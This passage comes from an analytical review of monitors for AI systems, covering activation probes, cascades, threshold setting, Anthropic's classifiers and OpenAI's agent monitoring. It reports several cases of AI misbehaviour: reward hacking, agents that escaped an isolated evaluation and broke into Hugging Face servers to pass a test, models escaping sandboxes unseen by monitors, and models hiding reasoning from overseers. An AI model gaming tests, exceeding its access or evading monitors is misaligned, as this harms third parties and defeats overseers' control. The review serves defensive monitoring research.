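The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between the two approaches. The low catch rates in the last row are for Llama Guard, which its developers hadn't trained to judge unfinished conversations, whereas the FineHarm verifier was trained on labelled tokens. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the maths verifier with Mistral's confidence in each token, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this cut the share of wrong solutions detected from above 90% to about 50%.

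### Task failure in agents and robots

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports the highest accuracy of these studies. The researchers ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, while measures of the agent's behaviour did far worse.

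A probe could score highly just by tracking how long the agent has been working, since an agent that is about to fail has often been at the task for a while. The researchers therefore removed all information about the step number that a linear probe could use, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer. The AUROC was 0.99 on types of task that were absent from the training data, which is evidence that the probes did not merely recognise certain tasks. In newly collected runs, it fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, which is still high, but the drop suggests that part of the original figure was specific to the first set of runs.

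Task difficulty remains a possible explanation, because it also varies within a type of task. For example, a mug on a kitchen counter is easier to get than one in a closed cupboard. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task from the same starting position would help settle this.

The probes also may not be detecting drift away from a goal. A separate probe identified the agent's current task with 83% balanced accuracy, so the activations contain information about the goal. But the directions that predicted different kinds of failure were similar, with a cosine of at least 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is consistent with the probes detecting a general signal that the agent is in trouble, which could arise whether it has forgotten the task or remembers it but is stuck.

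*Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a monitor that uses such a signal to stop agents that are unlikely to succeed, which frees compute for new attempts. A probe on activations gave earlier and better predictions than measures of behaviour, and adding those measures to the probe did not improve the predictions. This is plausible, because an agent's first few steps contain little behaviour to measure.

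The same paper explains how repeated checks can stop successful runs. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With 20 such checks, as few as 60% of successful runs may pass. A high AUROC for individual steps doesn't rule this out. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four sets of agent tasks, as evidence that good ranking doesn't guarantee useful first alerts at a low false-alarm rate.

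In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) recorded the activations of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the runs with the rectangle to identify steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs, it identified the last 15 steps before the logged failure with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, performed at chance.

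At the threshold the researchers set, however, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run with normal images. Some of these may have been justified, since the arm often fails with normal images too. But an operator who stopped the arm at each warning would interrupt nearly every run several times. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

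Another weakness is how the software timed failures. It logged a stall when the arm had made almost no progress towards its target for 25 steps. The 15 steps before that moment are therefore part of the stall, and a probe that flags them is detecting a failure already under way. If the software detected no stall, dropped object or wrong object, it used the end of the run as the time of failure, which could be long after the arm had lost any chance of recovering.

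Mahato and Ren used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed for the training and test runs, so they say their results show only that activations before a failure can be told apart in hindsight. Showing that activations can predict failure in new runs would need a separate test.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking can be as simple as filling an essay with keywords that an automatic grader looks for. Two studies from 2026 tried to detect it in activations while a model was working.

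In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) retrained several versions of three small models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families, with examples of reward hacking making up between 0% and 100% of the training data. They trained classifiers on features from sparse autoencoders to distinguish each model's 0% version from its 100% version, then applied the classifiers to the versions in between.

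The monitor averages its token scores over the whole reasoning or answer and makes one decision at the end. Its F1 on the mixed versions was between 0.76 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The token scores also showed that the signal's timing varied by model. In Llama, the signal was high at the start of the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it appeared late when only 5% or 10% of the training data was hacking, and was spread more evenly when the share was larger.

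An operator couldn't rely on one timing rule for all three models. An alarm based on the first 64 tokens might work for Llama but would probably miss much of the signal in Qwen.

The classifiers learned to tell two versions of a model apart, so the early signal in Llama may reflect retraining rather than predict whether a particular answer will be a hack. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, which fits this explanation. A better test would compare honest and hacked answers from the same version of the model.

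Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers much larger models. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internal states, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Some models copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves, and others reasoned about hidden tests.

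The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing average activations over simple examples of code. To check what it represented, they looked for ordinary internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer processors that manufacturers had designed to do well in speed tests, and another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles the code used to find the direction, which suggests that the direction represents cheating in general. But both passages describe cheating, so the signal might also rise when an agent reads about reward hacking or reports someone else's.

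Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that language models reading the reasoning missed. It suggests using the probes to pause training runs and stop hacks in progress. Those uses only require a probe to detect a hack before the agent receives its reward, not to predict it. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes signs such as a model recognising that it is being evaluated. If a model's thoughts about a test count as part of the hack, a probe that responds to those thoughts is detecting the hack as it happens.

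### How far ahead each monitor looks

| Study | What the monitor predicts or detects | How early | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AERIC* | Harmful text in a reply | Mostly by token 8, with no record of when harm began | It recognises harmful requests |
| Chan and colleagues | An unsafe final answer | Up to 50 sentences before the answer | It recognises topics the model usually refuses |
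| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | An unsafe or wrong final answer | During the reasoning | It recognises risky prompts or hard problems |
| Schirmer and colleagues | A harmful conversation or wrong solution | On average 14% to 40% of the way through | The harm or error is already in the text |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | Failure at a household task | Three steps | It recognises hard tasks |
| Mahato and Ren | Failure of a robot arm | Up to 15 steps before the logged failure | The failure has already begun |
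| Wilhelm and colleagues | Reward hacking | Scores at every token, decision at the end | It recognises a retrained model |
| Goodfire | Reward hacking by agents | While the agent is working | It responds to text about cheating |

These warnings could give an operator anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes. At 50 tokens a second, a warning eight tokens ahead gives 0.16 seconds, while one 50 sentences ahead gives 20 seconds if each sentence is 20 tokens long. A warning three steps ahead in an agent's work could give a few seconds or several minutes, depending on the tools the agent uses. Only the longest of these times would let a person respond.

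Chan and colleagues have the strongest evidence that a monitor can predict harm, because they know when the answer starts and they compare harmful requests that led to different outcomes. Their results also suggest that acting as early as possible is often unnecessary. The probe was most accurate at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer began. If the user doesn't see the reasoning, an operator can wait until then and lose only the compute used to generate it.

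An agent's operator may not be able to wait for the strongest evidence, because a tool call may do the damage first. A reliable warning three steps ahead would therefore be more useful for an agent than for a chatbot, but the best result so far comes from simulated household tasks, where the predicted event was failure to finish the job. An agent that deletes the wrong files may still finish its job, in which case a probe for task failure would not be expected to flag the deletion.

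## How accurate are monitors on traffic unlike their training data?

Many of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from tests that resembled the monitor's training data. Real traffic can be very different, because users paste in whole codebases, change the subject mid-conversation or disguise what they want. Two studies of probes seem to disagree about how much this matters. In one, some probes that worked on short prompts missed nearly every attack in long prompts. In the other, probes trained on invented conversations did well on real ones.

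### Probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to recognise because legitimate security questions look similar. A student asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a cyberattack.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several messages. It had no long prompts, because their activations take up so much memory that including them increased the resources needed for training 22-fold. For each probe design, the team trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set.

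The test data differed from the training data in several ways. The long prompts combined a short request with code from public repositories and could reach about a million tokens. In the multi-turn attacks, the user's intent became clear only after several messages. The researchers also made two adversarial sets, one by applying known jailbreaks to the short attacks and the other by having a language model rewrite each attack to disguise it. They checked that Gemini's responses to the rewritten attacks were still harmful.

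The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed, followed by its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. The last two monitors are language models that the team prompted to classify the text.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
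| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The mean linear probe and the attention probe look adequate on short prompts but are almost useless on long ones, because the harmless tokens dilute the signal. The probe the team selected for further experiments avoids this by using ten-token windows.

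The moving-average probe, which scores a text by its highest moving average, caught nearly all the long attacks. But it also flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and about 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These false positives make its low miss rates on the other attacks less impressive.

No monitor was best on every kind of shift. The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash but about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten ones. Flash flagged 14.1% of short, harmless questions about security, while the selected probe flagged 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

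These miss rates also depend on how the team weighed misses against false alarms. In an alternative analysis, the team gave missed attacks only a fifth as much weight when choosing each probe and its threshold. The selected design's false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but its miss rate on the rewritten attacks rose from 42.5% to 69.6%.

Adding long prompts to the training set also solved the length problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, and the window design missed almost as few without the extra training. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

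A developer could not have predicted these results from tests on data like the training data. Kramár and colleagues compared the designs on 12 public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, and the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, in a study of high-stakes conversations such as those about medical advice. They trained their probes on about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six existing datasets, five of which contained text written by people. The datasets included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and attempts in several languages to get harmful answers.

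Across the test sets, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

The results differ partly because the monitors were tested on different shifts. The test conversations came from new sources and covered new subjects, but none was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The stakes of a conversation are also usually apparent from much of its text, whereas a long attack on Gemini might contain one harmful sentence in a million tokens of code. Averaging over the whole text therefore works well for judging stakes but poorly for detecting such an attack.

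The high-stakes probes showed a mild form of the same weakness. McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult examples by hand and found that putting a harmful request after a harmless one could lower the score, as could jokes. A message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit was classed as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

The tests also differed in how many borderline cases they contained. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and discarded those with middling ratings or low confidence. This made the labels more reliable. In a post about the work, they report that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. But it also removed the cases that would be hardest for a monitor to classify. Kramár and colleagues instead included harmless questions,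 selected and labelled by security experts, that resembled attacks.

The two studies' results on probe accuracy differ less than their summaries suggest, because the headline figures measure different things. An AUROC of 0.91 measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the Gemini miss rates measure decisions at a threshold fixed in advance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe missed 57% of cases. This is a higher miss rate than the selected Gemini probe had on any of its attack sets, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

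Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, which was better than any of the language-model monitors. A developer can do this only after the new kind of traffic has arrived and been labelled, so it shortens the period of poor performance but doesn't prevent it.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can do well on familiar data by learning to recognise where an example came from. Many safety datasets contain only harmful examples or only harmless ones. If all the harmless examples are office emails and none of the harmful ones are, a probe can separate the two classes perfectly by detecting the email format, without learning anything about harm.

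*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much testing on prompts from the training collections inflates published results. Fomin combined 18 collections, with 105,000 prompts in total, and trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165. A separate classifier identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the probes could have relied on differences between collections instead of signs of malice. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not eliminate the drop.

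Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report a much larger failure. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one harmless collection, and it was at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections. On two other collections of harmful requests, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points. Some probes classified almost every harmful request as harmless.

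The researchers tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased them, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned to detect the phrasing of the harmful collection.

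These experiments are harsher than most real training procedures, because a probe trained on only two sources is likely to learn the differences between them. Accuracy also depends on the threshold. A probe that gives every unfamiliar prompt a lower score can have an accuracy near zero on harmful requests and still rank them above harmless ones. Fomin's figures are probably a better estimate of how a probe with varied training data would perform, and they still show a substantial drop in performance.

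Prompted probes, described earlier, can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to classify the user's message, and the software discarded that instruction before the model answered. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The benefit was small for Qwen, whose probe was already close to the maximum. The largest average gain was about half the smallest drop that Fomin measured.

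### When almost all traffic is harmless

Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but harmful cases are rare in real traffic. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor misses 10% of the harmful exchanges and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 harmful exchanges and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

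In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, d is the share of harmful cases the monitor detects and f is its false-alarm rate. Here π is 0.0001, d is 0.9 and f is 0.01, so P is 0.9%.

Catching more of the harmful exchanges barely changes this figure. A monitor that caught all 100 would add ten correct alarms to a total of more than 10,000. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless exchange in 11,000. The selected Gemini probe's false-alarm rate on short ordinary prompts was 0.7%, nearly 80 times as high.

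Whether false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If each one blocks an answer, the service wrongly refuses about 10,000 users per million exchanges. If a person spends three minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 500 hours. If an alarm only triggers another automated check, this many false alarms may be acceptable.

### Adding a second check

A cascade applies a check that uses little compute to all traffic and passes only some cases to a check that uses more. In the example, suppose every alarm goes to a language model that confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

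| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |

The language model reads about 10,000 exchanges instead of a million, so the cascade costs about 1% as much as running that model on everything. But the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, because the second check rejects a few correct alarms.

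Rejecting 99% of the false alarms is optimistic, because harmless traffic that triggers the first check is more likely to trigger the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of short ordinary prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about security. If the second check confirmed 14% of the false alarms, about 1,400 would remain, and only 6% of the final alarms would be correct. A cascade therefore works best when its two checks make different mistakes.

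Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. It sends only prompts with scores in between to the language model. This can correct some of the probe's misses as well as its false alarms, because the middle band includes attacks that the probe alone would have let through.

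Deferring about 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 3% according to an appendix to the paper) gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. Deferring more cases raised the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. The paper also describes a cascade that outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide, and most overlap. The team also found the lowest error by comparing many settings on the test data, which probably makes the best cascade look slightly better than it is.

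McKenzie and colleagues tested a similar cascade on high-stakes conversations. They ranked cases by the probe's score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a retrained 8-billion-parameter model as the second check, sending 40% of cases gave the same AUROC as running that model on all of them. The cascade performed almost as well as the strongest language model, which had 70 billion parameters, while using much less computation.

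A cascade cannot catch an attack that the first check confidently scores as harmless, because the second check never runs on it. A cascade with the mean linear probe as its first check would probably let through most long attacks, however good its language model was. Anthropic also uses a cascade in production (see the next section).

### Why AUROC says little about rare events

AUROC compares random pairs of harmful and harmless cases, so it is the same whether harmful cases make up half the traffic or one in 10,000. It also averages performance over every false-alarm rate, including rates of 30% or 60% that no operator would accept.

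AUROC can be misleading, as two hypothetical monitors that both have an AUROC of 0.9 show. Monitor A scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless one and the other 10% below all of them. Monitor B scores 10% of harmless cases above every harmful one and the other 90% below all of them. In the million exchanges, Monitor A can catch 90 harmful cases without a false alarm, while Monitor B has to raise 99,990 false alarms before it catches its first harmful case.

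A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts when its false-alarm rate is kept low. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. One probe with an AUROC of 0.917 caught 40% of harmful prompts, and another with an AUROC of 0.970 caught 71%.

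*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes a new analysis of the high-stakes data, in which a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of cases. The paper also tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out those instructions with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. That test was unusually strict because each case consisted of ten attempts and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit. A monitor judging only one attempt could use a lower threshold.

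Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator collects n harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is above α is then at most (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below 5%, the operator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 33,000 for the 0.009% in the earlier example. The cases must be independent and resemble later traffic. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new cases.

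### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also stop working when the prompts stay the same and the model changes. Shire and Kim kept their probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the model with another version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Most of these cases involved replacing a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, with its chat version, a bigger change than a routine update.

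An update can also make a monitor too lenient. When Shire and Kim replaced one version of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct with the next, the probe went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to catching 37%. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.978 to 0.973) because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts had fallen together.

An operator who checked only the AUROC after an update would miss nearly all such problems. In a wider set of comparisons, covering many layers of each model, a rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. Shire and Kim instead ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores. This method flagged 92% of those cases and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest.

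The operator can bring the false-alarm rate back down by setting a new threshold from the new scores of the same stored prompts. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this test, the rate returned to about 1% without any new labels. This works only if the stored prompts still resemble what users send. If traffic has changed along with the model, the operator needs a fresh sample.

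## How do deployed systems combine early monitors with output filters?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described working systems that pair probes with language models that read text. Anthropic's system stops people from getting a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's system watches the company's own agents for unauthorised actions.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

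The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were two separate language models. An input classifier read the user's prompt, and a streaming filter read the response as the main model generated it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. On real traffic, the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Most of the extra refusals were presumably of harmless requests.

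The streaming filter did not receive the prompt, so it sometimes lacked the context needed to interpret a response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then each new batch of the response together with the prompt. They later split this work between a smaller and a larger classifier, then replaced the smaller one with a linear probe.

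Testers who could earn bounties tried to defeat each version by getting it to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table below, a serious weakness is a single method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Computation, relative to the old design | Share of real traffic refused |
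|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Finding only two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries could be luck, since about four would be expected at the old design's rate. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is firmer evidence that reading the output with the input helps, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

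Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the probe was added, since Anthropic's more recent version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The probe mainly reduced the compute needed, and the final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-classifier cascade it replaced.

To reconstruct the saving, suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the two-classifier cascade, the small classifier used about a third of a unit and read everything, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A linear probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth as much. The cascade, newer models and better software had already cut the compute for these checks by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, so the full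 reduction is about 40-fold. If the old pair of classifiers still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model, the final system would add less than 1%.

### Two judges with different blind spots

In many cascades, the second check simply overrules the first. Anthropic's final system instead combines the two scores for every exchange that the probe passes on:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

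Suppose the system stops a response when z is above 0. A harmless chemistry question might score 1.5 on the probe and −3.0 on the classifier. Then z is −0.53, so the response continues. A disguised request for weapons information might score 4.0 on the probe and −1.0 on the classifier. Here z is 1.75, so the system stops a response that the classifier alone would have allowed.

Averaging helps only if the two checks make different errors. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on similar data. Pairing the probe with one classifier also let through fewer attacks than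 pairing two classifiers.

A likely reason is that the probe reads the protected model's own activations, while a text classifier has to interpret the exchange itself. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the test, which probably inflates the pairs' results slightly, but equal weights worked almost as well for the pair of probe and classifier.

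From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every million exchanges, the probe would have passed on about 55,000 and the combined score would have stopped about 500. More than 99% of the probe's alarms would therefore have used some extra computation without blocking an answer, whereas a probe that blocked responses at the same threshold would have been unusable.

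Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out such a method. Bounty testers had also found no such method against the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

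### OpenAI's layers

When a company monitors its own agents, there may be no forbidden text for a filter to block, because an agent may copy a password or disable a log with an ordinary command. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore treats blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers of protection, alongside alignment training and sandboxes (isolated environments where agents run code).

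IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI used a language model to review each of its internal coding agents' sessions, but only after the session had ended. The model examined the agent's tool use and written reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can help people explain an incident or find a pattern across sessions, but it runs too late to prevent damage within the session.

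By October, OpenAI had built a system with more layers, intended to let staff intervene before an incident grows. Like Anthropic's system, it is a cascade, with activation probes as the lowest layer. Above them, a language model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. More serious cases go to an investigating agent, then to a further automated investigation, and finally to people.

OpenAI also reviews a random sample of activity that the monitors did not flag. Without this sample, an operator can count false alarms but cannot estimate how many bad sessions the monitors missed. Suppose agents complete a million sessions in a month, the monitors flag 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 200 were bad. Staff then read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find two more bad ones. That rate suggests about 200 bad sessions among all the unflagged ones, which would mean the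 monitors missed about half of the bad sessions.

The estimate is rough because the reviewers found only two bad sessions. The true number of missed sessions could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720, a miss rate of 11% to 78%. Even if the reviewers had found none, as many as 300 bad sessions could remain. Estimating rare failures therefore requires very large samples, and the reviewers must be able to recognise a bad session.

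The sample also covers only activity that reaches the monitoring system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined how much activity reached the system as it stood on 21 July, and whether agents could disable its monitors. By then, a gap in coverage had already had serious consequences.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, swapped discoveries there, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging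 Face's production servers. A filter on the agents' final answers would probably have found nothing wrong, since the required answer was a short code proving they had solved the task.

The dates, most of them from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show how much warning there was.

| Date | Event | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff see an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | About six weeks |
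| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the shared service fails | 6 days |
| By about 10 July | A monitor of written reasoning would have paged staff, according to OpenAI | More than a day |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to uncover the activity | 8 days after |

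OpenAI had monitors that read written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It also did not use the automatic review of actions or the safety classifiers that protect its public products. Its statement that a monitor would have given more than a day's warning therefore describes what the system it was using in August would have done in July.

Such a monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents were open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token," and went on to call this arguably unauthorised. But testing a monitor on a known incident is an easy test, and OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of these behaviours. It doesn't say whether the "more than a day" figure depends on those improvements, or how many harmless sessions would have paged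 staff over the same weeks. If hundreds had, staff might have missed the alert that mattered.

Staff had an alert two weeks ahead, and a day would have been enough time to stop the evaluation. Axios reports that responders traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI adds that the people who handled the 5 July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. More warning would not obviously have helped, because nobody had settled what staff had to do when they received this kind of alert.

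For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, agents carried on when an alert was ambiguous. The company also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. It wants to eventually automate shutdowns for severe cases.

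AISI made a similar change after agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations until it had tightened internet access, redesigned the tests and begun monitoring them in real time.

### As written reasoning becomes less dependable

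The monitor in OpenAI's retrospective claim depends on agents writing down what they are doing. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that this might not last. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten work can also do a good deal of planning that doesn't appear in its text.

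Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can do this when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it uninstructed.

If an agent's reasoning becomes less informative, an operator can monitor its actions instead, but those are becoming less informative too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes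 that needed the most complicated actions.

OpenAI concluded in a November 2026 study that written reasoning will become harder to rely on as models improve. The study found that models that predict text better also tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. Pretraining is meant to improve text prediction, which suggests that this change will be hard to avoid. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI reached its conclusion while acknowledging that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

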